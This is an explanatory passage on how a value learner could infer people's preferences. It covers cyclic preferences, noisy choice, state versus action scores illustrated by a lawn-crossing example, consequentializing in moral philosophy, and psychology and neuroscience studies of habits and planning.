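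Seventeen of the 62 students preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. In each of those comparisons the preferred option is ahead on two of the three attributes, and May explained the cycle as the result of majority voting among the attributes. If every student had tossed a coin for each pair, we would expect about eight to produce this cycle and about eight the reverse one, but no one produced the reverse cycle.

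May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that in many economic situations, utility theory cannot represent people's preferences even approximately. The evidence, 17 students and three hypothetical spouses, is thin for such a broad conclusion. The preprint *Transitive Mate Preferences* describes a similar, more recent study in which people chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners. Four models with transitive preferences all explained the choices better than four models that allowed cycles.

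Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce preference cycles that wavering could not explain. People often choose differently when they face the same pair twice, so he counted someone as preferring an option only if they chose it more than half the time. He wrote that by this standard no earlier preference experiment, including May's, had found a significant violation of transitivity.

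Tversky used five gambles, A to E. Gamble A paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but had a slightly higher chance of winning, ending with E, which paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. The cards showed the payoff as a number but the probability only as a slice of a disc, which made neighbouring probabilities hard to tell apart. He expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose by payoff, but to choose by probability when the gambles were far apart in the series.

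He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for signs of this pattern and invited back the eight who showed it. Each of them chose between the options in every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six of the eight had cyclic preferences, and a statistical test rejected transitivity for five. One student preferred A to B 75% of the time, B to C 85%, C to D 80% and D to E 85%, but preferred E to A 85% of the time.

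A second experiment, about choosing college applicants, gave similar results. None of the students realised that their preferences were cyclic, and a few emphatically denied that they could be. After Tversky explained the rule to one of them, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

Because Tversky screened his participants, his results show that some people choose in cycles, but not how common this is. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening standard with the original gambles, but only six did when the gaps in probability were twice as wide.

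### Why voting between criteria produces cycles

Tversky also worked out which ways of choosing can lead to cycles. Cycles cannot occur if a person scores each option separately and picks the one with the higher score, however they arrived at the scores. But people may instead compare options one attribute at a time, convert each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitive choices only if each advantage is proportional to the difference in subjective value behind it.

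Majority voting is far from proportional, because a flat gains one vote for being cheaper whether the difference is £5 or £500. The woman's preferences cycle because her rule ignores how much better one flat is than another. If a person with the same three concerns traded them off at fixed rates, her preferences would never cycle, and a single score would describe them fully.

How people compare options therefore matters as much as how many criteria they have. Tversky thought seeing options one at a time would encourage people to score each as a whole, while seeing them attribute by attribute would encourage people to compare them piecemeal. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) links evaluating each option as a whole to transitive choice, and describes violations of transitivity as rare and debated.

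### Are the cycles just noise?

Much of that debate is about whether the observed cycles are just error. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that they lacked unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) had 220 participants judge each problem four times so that he could separate errors from real preferences. He found about 3% violations of transitivity.

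A person with several criteria might consult one of them at random for each choice instead of combining them by voting. If the woman did this with the three rankings from the first example, she would choose x over y two times in three, y over z two times in three, and z over x two times in three. Her preferences would look cyclic, even though each choice follows an ordinary transitive ranking. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use this case to show that choice frequencies alone cannot prove that preferences are cyclic. The same frequencies could even come from someone who values all three options equally, if the noise in her choices had the right shape.

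One method uses how long people take to decide. Close calls are slow and error-prone, so mistakes should tend to be slow. If, within every time limit, a person chooses x over y more often than y over x, then under the method's assumptions she prefers x, whatever the distribution of the noise. If every preference in a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) passes this test, the cycle cannot come from transitive preferences plus noise.

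Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles much like Tversky's. One participant's choices formed a cycle with frequencies of 65%, 90% and 60%, and every link passed. Another's formed a cycle with frequencies of 55%, 80% and 60%, but one link failed, so that cycle might have been noise. By a rougher count, 54% of the apparent cycles in one experiment and 90% in the other consisted entirely of fast decisions.

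So some people have truly cyclic preferences about some options. But these experiments used options designed to bring out cycles, so Birnbaum's 3% is probably a better guide to what a learner would encounter in ordinary life.

Criteria can conflict without producing a cycle, so we can't infer from consistent choices that people rarely have conflicting criteria. Suppose the woman ranks three flats x, y, z on rent and on light, and z, y, x on distance. Distance is outvoted on every pair, so she chooses x over y, y over z and x over z, just as she would if she ignored distance. Conflict produces a cycle only when different criteria are outvoted on different pairs.

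### Counting the criteria

Since one ranking cannot explain cyclic choices, a learner might look for the smallest number of rankings that can. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) studies this approach. In that paper, a set of rankings explains a person's choices if the option she chooses from each menu is the best on that menu according to at least one of the rankings. The opening example is a diner who chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain his choices, one for restaurants that serve frog's legs and one for those that don't. He may have inferred something about the kitchen from the second menu.

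But this method can explain anyone's choices, because N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options. To see why, let b be any option the person does not choose from the full menu, and for every other option write a ranking that puts it first and b second. When she chooses something other than b, the ranking headed by that option explains it. When she chooses b, the menu must be missing at least one option, and the ranking headed by a missing option then puts b above everything on the menu. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as N grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need all N − 1 rankings. We therefore learn almost nothing from an explanation unless it uses few rankings.

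Even when a few rankings explain a person's choices, their number can differ from the number of criteria she uses. If someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy, explaining her choices takes three rankings once there are eight slices, though she ranks the slices only by size. For the woman with four flats, the number is too low. Her rankings for light and distance explain all six of her choices between pairs of flats, so a learner looking for the shortest list would conclude that she doesn't care about rent. Kalai and colleagues accept that their method ignores context, and that knowing what the options are and what the person was thinking about would often suggest a better explanation.

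Knowing how the person combines her criteria doesn't help much either. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) studied models in which a decision combines the preferences of several "selves". They found that even a complete theory of how the preferences combine typically has no testable implications unless the number of selves is limited. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2012), quantified this flexibility by showing that, under one extra assumption, at most five "reasons" are generally enough to account for each "mistake".

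Limiting the toy agent's rule to three criteria still constrains it very little. A majority vote over three rankings can reproduce any pattern of strict pairwise choices among seven options or fewer. For example, Tversky's student with the strong cycle seemed to ignore small differences in probability. But she would have the same preferred gamble in all ten pairs if she took a majority vote of three criteria that ranked the gambles A, B, C, D, E; D, E, A, B, C; and C, E, B, D, A. A learner that assumed three voting criteria would therefore infer them from her choices even if she didn't have them.

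### What a single utility function would report

Most value learners would fit one utility function rather than several criteria, and treat whatever it failed to explain as noise. What such a learner infers about the woman depends on which of her choices are in its data.

Suppose a learner observes the first example, where her choices among three flats form a cycle, and sees each pair equally often. Each flat wins one comparison and loses one, so the best-fitting noisily rational model gives all three the same score. This implies that she is indifferent and chooses at random, although she never hesitates and every choice is predictable.

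With the four flats, x and a each win two comparisons out of three, while b and y each win one. The fitted model scores x and a equally, and b and y equally but lower, with a gap of about 1.1 times the noise parameter σ. It predicts that she will choose a over b 75% of the time, when she actually chooses b every time. But it still ranks x above y. Whenever X is better than Y on every criterion, X beats Y and everything Y beats, so X wins more comparisons and gets a higher score. A learner that is trained on every pair equally often and then maximises the fitted utility will therefore pass the unanimity test, even though its assumptions about noise are wrong.

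It fails when the data are less balanced. She takes each flat equally often when choosing from the full list of four, so a learner that sees only those choices concludes that the flats are equally good and has no reason to avoid y.

A learner that sees only the swaps is worse off. It sees her give up x for a, a for b, and b for y. A single utility function that ranks the flats y, b, a, x explains all three choices without any noise. Nothing in these choices indicates a problem, so the learner will confidently move her from x to y, which is more expensive, darker and further from work.

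## What is the difference between scoring a state and scoring an action?

The criteria in the flat-hunting examples all score outcomes, but a criterion may instead score actions. A learner has to find out which of the two a criterion scores, and whether the score reflects the worth of the state or action in itself or everything the person expects to follow from it. These questions are independent, so there are four kinds of score.

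| What the person scores | Worth in itself | Everything expected from then on |
|---|---|---|
| A state s | R(s) | V(s) |
| An action a in a state s | R(s,a) | Q(s,a) |

### Dana and the lawn

Dana wants to reach the other side of a lawn. She walks round it, even though that takes 2 units of time and effort and cutting across would take no effort.

Perhaps she cares about the grass. Walking on it damages it, and she scores a damaged lawn −3 no matter what caused the damage. This is a state criterion, and the −3 is a value of R(s).

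She might instead object to walking on grass itself. The act then scores −3 whether or not it does harm, so her criterion is an action criterion and the −3 is a reward of the form R(s,a).

Or she may mind neither the grass nor the act, but expect a fine. A warden catches one person in ten and the fine is 30, so her expected loss is 3. The fine arrives by post, so nothing bad has happened to her yet when she reaches the far side, and that state has a reward of 0. But its long-run value V(s) is −3, because a fine may be on its way.

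Finally, Dana may act from habit. She has gone round so often that she no longer weighs her options, and her planner produces the same walk whatever the scores are. A habit like this may have started as a score. In Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Rawat and Rust describe, the learner keeps one number for each action in each state and adjusts it after every attempt. That number approaches Q(s,a), but nobody could tell from a low number whether fines or muddy shoes caused it.

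### How the four scores fit together

Let P(s′|s,a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and suppose a person collects the reward for a state on arriving there. Then

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) [R(s′) + βV(s′)]

V(s) = max Q(s,a),

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that could follow and the maximum is over the actions open to her in s. The number β, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Dana's walk is short, so we can set it to 1. Rawat and Rust use a single reward r(s,a) in their version. Splitting the reward in two shows whether the worth belongs to the act or to the state it produces.

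On the right-hand side, the −3 appears in R(s′) for the grass, in R(s,a) for the treading and in V(s′) for the fine. The left-hand side is the same in all three cases. Crossing has a Q of −3 and walking round has a Q of −2, so V at the edge of the lawn is −2.

The advantage of an action is

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

An action's optimal advantage measures how much it lowers the reward a person can expect, compared with acting optimally (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*). The best action has an advantage of 0, and any worse action has a negative one. For Dana, walking round has an advantage of 0 and crossing has one of −1.

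An action's advantage depends on the alternatives. If a flood lowers the Q of taking the path to −5, crossing still has a Q of −3, but it is now the better option. Its advantage therefore rises to 0, even though Dana thinks no better of crossing than before.

orthonormal writes of heuristics for judging the "overall desirability" of outcomes. "Overall" suggests V, which counts everything that follows, but a rough and half-conscious judgement could be any of the four. Dana's feeling that crossing is bad might be about a trampled lawn, about the act of trampling, about the trouble she would then be in, or about crossing as a plan, all things considered.

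The difference matters when the environment's dynamics change, because the reward stays the same but V and Q have to be recomputed. A learner that recorded Dana's fear of fines as a reward would expect her to avoid the grass even in a park with no warden.

### Which observations tell the explanations apart?

Dana's choices on an ordinary day don't show whether she minds the damage, the treading or the fine. If she is noisily rational with σ at 1, she walks round 73% of the time in all three cases, because the formula for noisy choice uses only Q, and Q is the same in each. To tell the explanations apart, the learner has to observe her when something changes Q under one explanation but not the others.

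On a frozen morning, walking on the grass cannot damage it. If damage was Dana's only worry, she now crosses. If she objects to treading on the grass at all, she still walks round. She also walks round if she fears a fine, since the warden fines people in any weather.

When Dana knows the warden is off duty, only the fear of a fine disappears, so only that explanation predicts that she will cross.

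Now suppose a van is about to drive over the lawn, causing damage that anyone who cares about grass would score at −30. Dana can stop it by stepping onto the grass and waving. If she cares about the lawn, she steps onto it, because that scores −3, while walking round and letting the van through scores −32. If she objects to the act of stepping on grass, or fears only a fine, stepping on it still scores −3 and walking round still scores −2, so she walks round and the van ruins the lawn.

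The flooded path separates an objection to treading from a habit, which none of these observations does. When going round has a cost of 5, everyone who weighs the options crosses, while a person acting from habit wades round, at least the first few times.

| Why Dana walks round | Frozen ground | Warden off duty | Van approaching | Flooded path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the grass | Crosses | Walks round | Steps on | Crosses |
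| The act of treading | Walks round | Walks round | Stays off | Crosses |
| Risk of a fine | Walks round | Crosses | Stays off | Crosses |
| Habit | Walks round | Walks round | Stays off | Walks round |

Each row is different, so a learner that saw all four situations could identify the explanation if Dana made no errors and had only one reason. If her choices are noisy, the learner needs repeated observations. At σ = 1, Dana walks round on 12% of frozen mornings if she cares about the grass and on 73% if she objects to treading. Each frozen morning she walks round is then evidence of about six to one in favour of the objection to treading.

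Her behaviour is harder to interpret if she has more than one reason not to cross. If damage and the expected fine each count 1.5 against crossing, removing either one is enough to make her cross, so she crosses on frozen mornings and also on the warden's days off. A learner that allowed only one reason could not explain both observations.

### Turning an action score into a state score

When the ground is frozen, Dana ends up on the far side of an undamaged lawn whether she crosses it or walks round. An ordinary state criterion, which scores only where she is and how the grass looks, must give both results the same score. But Dana cares which route she takes, so this criterion cannot capture her objection to treading on the grass.

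The remedy is to record the action in the state, as "has just eaten cake" did for the cake eater. "On the far side" becomes two states, "on the far side, having just trodden on the grass" and "on the far side, having just walked round", and the first gets the −3. Every Q stays the same, so every prediction does too. The word "just" is necessary because "has trodden on the grass at some time" would remain true at every later step, and Dana would receive the −3 each time.

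This rewriting always works for a reward R(s,a), but it makes the problem larger. Suppose there are 1,000 states and four actions. If treading scores the same everywhere, recording the last action is enough, and the learner has 4,000 states. If the score also depends on where the person was standing, the record must include the previous state too, which gives up to four million combinations. According to Rawat and Rust, the work in one pass of a basic solution method is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Going from 1,000 states to 4,000 multiplies the work by 16, unless the program skips the new transitions that never happen, which are most of them.

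A second drawback of scoring actions is weaker generalisation. If a learner knows that Dana scores damage at −3, and knows how tyres affect grass, it can predict what she will do on a bicycle. A learner that has a score only for "has just walked on the grass" can't make this prediction, because it has no score for "has just cycled on the grass". A broader label, such as "has just gone on the grass by any means", would cover both, but the learner would be guessing that Dana groups her actions this way. One practical advantage of an action score is that a learner can use it without knowing how walking affects grass.

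The new state also needs to record who acted. Suppose that on a frozen morning two strangers are about to cross the grass, and Dana can stop them only by stepping on it herself. If the state records only that somebody trod on the grass, and each treading scores −3, she should step on it, since one treading is better than two. But Dana objects to treading on the grass herself and has no particular wish to police other people, so predicting that she stays off requires a state that records whether she was the one who trod on it.

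Knowing who acted also matters for damage. On ordinary days, on frozen mornings and when the warden is away, a Dana who minds only the damage she does herself behaves exactly like one who cares about the lawn. They behave differently in the van case, because only the Dana who cares about the lawn will damage a little of it to save the rest.

### Outcomes that include the act

Economists and philosophers have argued over the same rewriting. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguishes a culmination outcome, the final result alone, from a comprehensive outcome, which includes the process that led to it. If Dana crosses in summer, the culmination outcome is a lawn with footprints, and the comprehensive outcome also includes the fact that Dana chose to make them. Someone who dislikes making footprints can still be maximising if we let her preferences range over comprehensive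 outcomes.

Sen points out that preferences may depend on who does the choosing. If a friend marched Dana across the grass, the footprints would be the same, but she might not mind them. He adds that people sometimes have to choose before they have finished judging. Dana cannot wait at the edge of the lawn indefinitely, so her walk may not reflect a settled ranking.

Moral philosophers call this rewriting consequentializing. Consequentialists hold that an act is right when no available alternative has a better outcome. Their critics reply that some acts, such as breaking a promise, can be wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, accommodates such objections by counting whatever features of an action the critic considers relevant among its consequences. Breaking a promise then has the bad consequence that a promise has been broken.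 Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the method works for any plausible moral theory.

The philosophers also had to record who acted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise. But if broken promises are equally bad whoever breaks them, two are worse than one and Abe should break his. Consequentializers therefore usually let each person rank outcomes differently, so that Abe ranks his own broken promise below two broken by others.

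Even a score that depends on who does the killing is not always enough. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz, 2020) describes a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless you push a man into its path. You set the trolley going yourself, so pushing him would reduce the number of murders you commit from five to one. Anyone who still thinks pushing him is wrong has to make the badness of a killing depend on when it happens as well as on who does it.

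The same problem arises in the lawn example. Suppose treading on the grass once today would save Dana from treading on it twice tomorrow. If she adds up her action rewards, she compares −3 with −6 and treads on it today. Raising the penalty doesn't change her choice, because the penalty applies once today and twice tomorrow. A person who refuses to tread on the grass even to reduce her own future treading is therefore not maximising a sum of rewards that includes a large negative R(s,a). She is closer to someone who looks only at the immediate score of each act. A learner that assumes she plans ahead cannot represent her refusal with any fixed penalty, however large, unless it also lets the score of an act depend on when she is judging it.

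### What the rewriting cannot capture

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) proves that some moral theories cannot be consequentialized. He defines an outcome as the whole world that would result from an act, including the act itself, and counts a theory as consequentialist only if exactly one complete ranking of worlds picks out all its right acts. He shows that this requirement is equivalent to three conditions.

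One condition is agent neutrality, which means that what is right among a given set of worlds does not depend on who is choosing. Abe's case violates it. An obvious fix is to rank pairs of a world and a person, so that "this world, as Abe" can rank differently from "this world, as Bert". Brown objects that too many rankings would then fit the same verdicts about right and wrong. Nobody ever chooses between being Abe in one world and being Bert in another, so how those pairs compare can't be determined from such verdicts. This defeats the idea of a single good that everyone should maximise, but it need not be a problem for a learner that only models Dana, since it doesn't have to compare her position with anyone else's.

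Another condition is that in every situation, at least one option is right. A theory with absolute prohibitions can break this condition, because every option may violate at least one of them. A complete ranking of a finite list meets it, because something is always at the top. Some philosophers reply that a ranking could go in a circle, with every option below some other, like the cyclic preferences of the woman choosing between flats.

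Brown calls the remaining condition dominance. If x is right and y is wrong when both are available, then y must be wrong whenever x is available. He shows that a rule of accepting any option that is good enough can violate this condition. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the greatest well-being on offer. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If the third option is worth 60 instead, the threshold drops to 80 and both are right. No fixed ranking of the options can produce both results.

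Many people settle for good enough, so this limit matters to a learner. The learner could add the list of available options to the state, just as it added the action. But then it couldn't use an option's score on one list to infer anything about the same option on another list unless it also worked out the rule that connects the two.

### Is the distinction only notation?

Dreier thinks that where the rewriting succeeds, it shows there was no real disagreement. In later work, quoted in Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, he calls a theory and its rewritten counterpart "notational variants of one another". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to giving the temperature of boiling water as 100 degrees Celsius or 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Dreier's reason, taken from Philippa Foot, is that we have no idea of a good outcome independent of our ideas about what to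 choose. If "better" just means "more worth choosing", everyone is trying to bring about the better outcome.

As far as choices go, he is right by construction. Dana would act the same way on every lawn whether she objected to treading on grass or wanted to avoid worlds in which she had just trodden on it, so no record of her walks could show which was true.

Schroeder objects that a moral theory also explains why acts are right or wrong, and that the rewriting can keep the verdicts while losing the explanation. His example is a view Robert Nozick once sketched, that people should maximise happiness but never sacrifice one human being for another. Happiness comes in degrees, and people can trade some of it for more elsewhere, whereas under the prohibition an act is simply allowed or forbidden. Someone who holds this view has good reason to call happiness "good" and not to use that word for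 obeying the prohibition.

Merging the scores for states and actions into one ranking also hides acts that Schroeder calls better-but-wrong. For example, many people would say that a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes acts wrongly but produces a better result. A single ranking can place this act just below what is permissible, next to giving slightly too little to charity.

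Dana's scores can hide the same thing. Suppose she treasures the lawn but considers treading on it out of the question, and the van arrives on a frozen morning. Letting the van through lowers her score by 30, and walking round lowers it by 2. To predict that she stays off, a learner might set her penalty for treading at 33. Stepping on the grass then has an advantage of −1, the same as crossing had on an ordinary day, even though she has just watched the lawn she loves being destroyed.

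Muñoz raises a different objection. He argues that outcome-based scoring is attractive because an act seems to be nothing more than bringing about an outcome, so only the outcome could make it wrong. But consequentializers say that killing one person is worse than letting five die, even though killing has better effects. Once they attribute that badness to the act itself, they give up the view of action that made only outcomes seem to matter. Defenders reply that people have a special responsibility for their own acts, which gives Abe an independent reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise.

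Schroeder also notices that Portmore and Dreier cannot both be right. Portmore recommends the rewritten theory as more attractive than the original. His view requires the two to be different theories, but Dreier says they are the same.

For a value learner, Dreier's equivalence holds only if the rewriting is complete, down to who acted and when. A learner working from a limited record cannot be sure its rewriting is complete. "Somebody has trodden on the grass" and "Dana has trodden on the grass" explain her walks equally well while she is alone in the park, but they imply opposite choices when the two strangers arrive. The format a learner starts with will influence which details it leaves out. Schroeder describes a similar omission in health economics, where analysts can adjust cost-effectiveness calculations to reflect how benefits are distributed. They rarely do, even when they agree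 that distribution matters, because the simplest calculation counts only the total.

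## Do people judge outcomes or actions?

Treading on the frozen lawn did no damage, so that case showed whether Dana minded the damage or the treading itself. Cushman, Gray and colleagues ran much the same test on real people in *Simulating Murder* (2012). They asked volunteers to do things that looked like serious violence but hurt nobody, and measured how their bodies reacted.

The experiment had 108 participants in three groups. The first group attacked a research assistant in ways everyone knew were fake. They hit his shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in his face and drew a rubber knife across his throat. They also smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The second group watched someone else do all this. The third made similar movements with no violent meaning, such as hammering an imaginary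 nail.

The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels narrow, as they tend to under unpleasant stress. In the minute before each act, it rose by an average of 75 in people about to commit the pretend violence, 34 in people about to watch it, and 29 in the harmless group. The groups already differed in the first of these minutes, before anyone had done or seen any of the acts.

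People who disliked only the harm should have reacted about equally to doing and to watching, since the result was the same. Cushman and colleagues therefore conclude that people are averse to the act itself. However, the measurements varied widely, and the performers and watchers reported feeling about equally bad afterwards. It is also possible, as with Dana, that participants mind only the damage they personally cause. A participant who pictures a shattered shin may recoil from being the one who shattered it, which is a judgement about an outcome if the outcome includes who caused it.

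Only one participant refused to perform any of the acts. A learner that recorded only behaviour would have had data on dozens of people agreeing to fire a gun in a man's face, and little evidence that they minded doing so.

### From a physical reaction to a moral judgement

Most people say it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but few say it is right to push a man in front of it for the same result. Cushman (2013) explains the difference with two processes. One attaches value to actions, such as hitting, and the other to expected outcomes, such as a broken nose. The two processes conflict over pushing the man, but much less over flipping a switch, because the first process attaches little negative value to that action.

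Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) tried to separate people's aversion to harmful acts from their concern for victims. Cushman describes studies in which the same three researchers asked people how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife, or to see a footballer break his leg. Answers to questions like the one about stabbing strongly predicted who would judge it wrong for someone else to sacrifice one person to save several, even when people completed the two questionnaires two years apart, while answers to questions like the one about the footballer predicted this weakly or not at all.

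The physical evidence for the same link is less specific. *Simulating Murder* found that people whose blood vessels narrowed more were less willing to sacrifice one person to save many (a correlation of −0.32 among 71 people). But the correlation was almost the same (−0.31 among 51 people) when the stressful task was counting backwards in sevens, which has no moral content. Part of the link may therefore be that some people react more strongly to stress.

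The answer also depends on which judgement people are asked to make. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes an experiment about Jenny, who welds a piece of metal in a sculpture class. The researchers varied whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she thought she would, and whether she did. Judgements of how wrongly she acted depended on her beliefs and desires and hardly at all on the burn, but judgements of how much blame she deserved also depended on the burn.

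### Where an action's value comes from

Cushman connects his two processes to two ways of learning from reward. A model-based learner builds a model of what leads to what, uses it to predict where each course of action would end, and picks the best. A model-free learner, such as one that uses Q-learning, has no such model and relies on a stored value for each action. If the stored value is 1.3 and the action brings a reward of 2.0, the learner might raise the value to 1.5.

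The model-free learner also treats reaching a highly valued action as a kind of reward. If pressing a lever brings food, pressing it gains value, then walking to the lever does, and so on back to the door of the cage. The animal can then follow a long and sensible route without representing the food at the end of it.

Experiments on rats show the difference between valuing an action and valuing its outcome. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in food, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, which a stored value for pressing would explain. Under others it stops, presumably because it expects food and doesn't want any. Cushman infers that rats, like people, have both mechanisms.

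Model-free learning complicates the idea of an action criterion because it estimates Q(s,a), not R(s,a). Cushman acknowledges that the reward behind either kind of learning could attach to outcomes, such as a full stomach, or to actions, such as shovelling in food. A man who recoils from pushing people may therefore object to pushing itself, or he may have learned a low estimate for it in childhood, when pushing led to tears and scoldings. His recoil feels the same either way. But in the second case the estimate could be badly out of date, and a machine that treated it as one of his values would be preserving an old prediction of what pushing leads to.

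*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) makes a similar proposal but adds a third system, a Pavlovian one that produces fixed reflexes, such as holding still when something bad seems likely. In this account, each system assigns values to the available actions, and the sums determine how likely the person is to choose each one. Pushing a man off a bridge gets a lower total than opening a trapdoor under him, because pushing people has led to worse results in the past and brings screams and frightened faces to mind.

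Crockett also suggests that people object more to using a death to save others than to causing one as a side effect because they tend to stop thinking along a path once it reaches something horrible. Suppose saving five lives counts as +5 and one death as −1, and take the extreme case in which a person ignores the horrible event and everything beyond it. If the trolley is diverted onto a side track, the death is on a separate branch from the rescue, so ignoring it leaves +5. If the man's body has to stop the trolley, the rescue lies beyond the death, so the person ignores both and the score is 0. Without this pruning, both choices would score +4.

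In this example the person has only a state criterion, which scores lives and deaths, but behaves as if he followed a rule against using people. A learner that assumed he followed every path to its end when planning would have to add an action criterion to explain his behaviour. Crockett synthesised earlier findings and did not test her account against new data, but it does show that the planner can produce much of what looks like a judgement about actions.

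### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a game to separate stored action values from planning, and many researchers have since used it. A player first chooses left or right. Left leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow one 30% of the time, and right does the opposite. Each screen offers two more options, whose chances of paying out change gradually during the game.

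Rounds with an unusual turn help distinguish model-free players from planners. Suppose the player goes left, lands on yellow against the odds, and wins. A simple model-free player is now more likely to go left again, because going left led to a win. A planner is more likely to go right, because right usually leads to yellow, where the win happened.

Daw and colleagues found both influences in people's choices. They had expected one brain signal to reflect only stored values, but it also reflected both influences, in roughly the proportions that best explained the choices. Later studies report similar mixtures. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* gives an average weight of 0.63 on a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (pure planning), with a standard deviation of 0.22 between people.

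These weights are less reliable than they look. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that some model-free strategies can look like planning. For example, a player might learn that going right tends to be rewarded after a win on yellow, and follow that rule without a model of how the game works. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) found that small changes to the design can make a purely model-free player produce the pattern usually taken as evidence of planning. In 2020, Feher da Silva and Hare reported an experiment in which people given fuller instructions chose almost entirely by planning. They argued that a planner who misunderstands the game can appear to mix planning with model-free learning.

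Effort also affects the measured weight. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, the original game gave players little incentive to plan. A weight of 0.63 may therefore describe only how a person plays one game under one set of instructions, and a learner could not safely use it to predict how the same person chooses a flat.

The game also doesn't show what people find rewarding. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* sets out the standard analysis, in which both strategies estimate Q(s,a) and differ only in how they compute it. The reward is a point or some money at the end, whichever strategy the player uses. The game therefore gives evidence about how people plan, but it wasn't designed to test whether they value an action, such as going left, for its own sake.

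### Juice and eye movements

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain assigns value to goods or to actions. On the goods view, a monkey first decides which juice it wants and then works out how to get it. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad supported this view in 2006 with recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. Many neurons there tracked how much a monkey valued a juice, regardless of where the juice's symbol appeared on the screen or which eye movement the monkey had to make to get it.

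On the other view, the brain assigns values to the available movements, which then compete. Cushman cites recordings from the striatum, a region deep in the brain, in which neurons seemed to encode the value of individual actions. But Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein showed in 2018 that standard analyses can find such "action-value" neurons even in recordings unrelated to the task. The evidence that the brain assigns values to goods doesn't depend on those analyses in the same way, but it doesn't rule out action values elsewhere in the brain.

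If the goods view is right, a learner has reason to expect people's preferences to stay the same when the way they obtain things changes. Someone who prefers apple juice will reach for it whether it is on the left or the right. But these experiments use movements that nobody could care about, so they provide little evidence about Dana, who may care only about the movement.

### What if no values are stored at all?

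Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not, by default, compute economic values, which are numbers on a common scale for comparing things like juice, money and rest. Researchers estimate an option's value from an animal's choices and then find neurons whose activity rises and falls with the estimate. This correlation is weaker evidence for such values than it seems, because an animal also pays attention to an option it likes and prepares to move, and neurons involved in either would show the same pattern.

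Their alternative is that animals learn policies directly. When an action turns out well, the animal becomes more likely to repeat it, but doesn't need to record what the action is worth. People also use rules of thumb that never produce a score, such as buying the brand they recognise. On this account, a learner that fits a utility function to someone's choices may predict those choices well but describe something that exists only in the learner's model.

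Model-free learning depends on reward, but in a 2019 model by Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig, a habit grows stronger whenever a person repeats an action, however it turns out. If each repetition closes a tenth of the gap between a habit's strength and its maximum of 1, a driver who takes the river road every evening has a habit of strength 0.65 after ten evenings and 0.96 after thirty, even if every trip was dreary. The model also needs no stored value to explain why the rat keeps pressing the lever when it is full, since having pressed it before is enough.

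If such a driver took the river road 96% of the time purely out of habit, a value learner using a noisily rational model with σ at 1 would wrongly infer that the road was worth about 3.2 points more to her than the motorway. Another year of the same behaviour would make the learner more confident in this mistaken inference.

This objection holds where repetition alone sustains a choice, because there is then no current judgement to recover. But outcomes clearly control some behaviour. Rats sometimes stop pressing a lever for food they no longer want, and players of the two-step game take rare transitions into account. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig themselves include a goal-directed system alongside habit. Direct policy learning also needs some signal that an action turned out well, so a criterion may guide the learning even if none is used in the finished choice. To infer that criterion, a value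 learner would have to observe how the person's behaviour changed after good and bad results, which a record of settled behaviour doesn't show.

Nobody has measured what share of ordinary choices is like this. Laboratory games probably understate it, because they put people in unfamiliar situations and pay them to think.

### Values in the questions people ask

All these accounts start from a list of states and actions, but real decisions rarely come with one. Some philosophers argue that part of what a person values lies in how she draws up the list. For example, a woman who grew up keeping Jewish dietary law and is now a committed atheist might no longer think it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But she might still plan dinner by first asking whether to have meat or dairy, and end up with a different meal than if she had asked whether she wanted something spicy.

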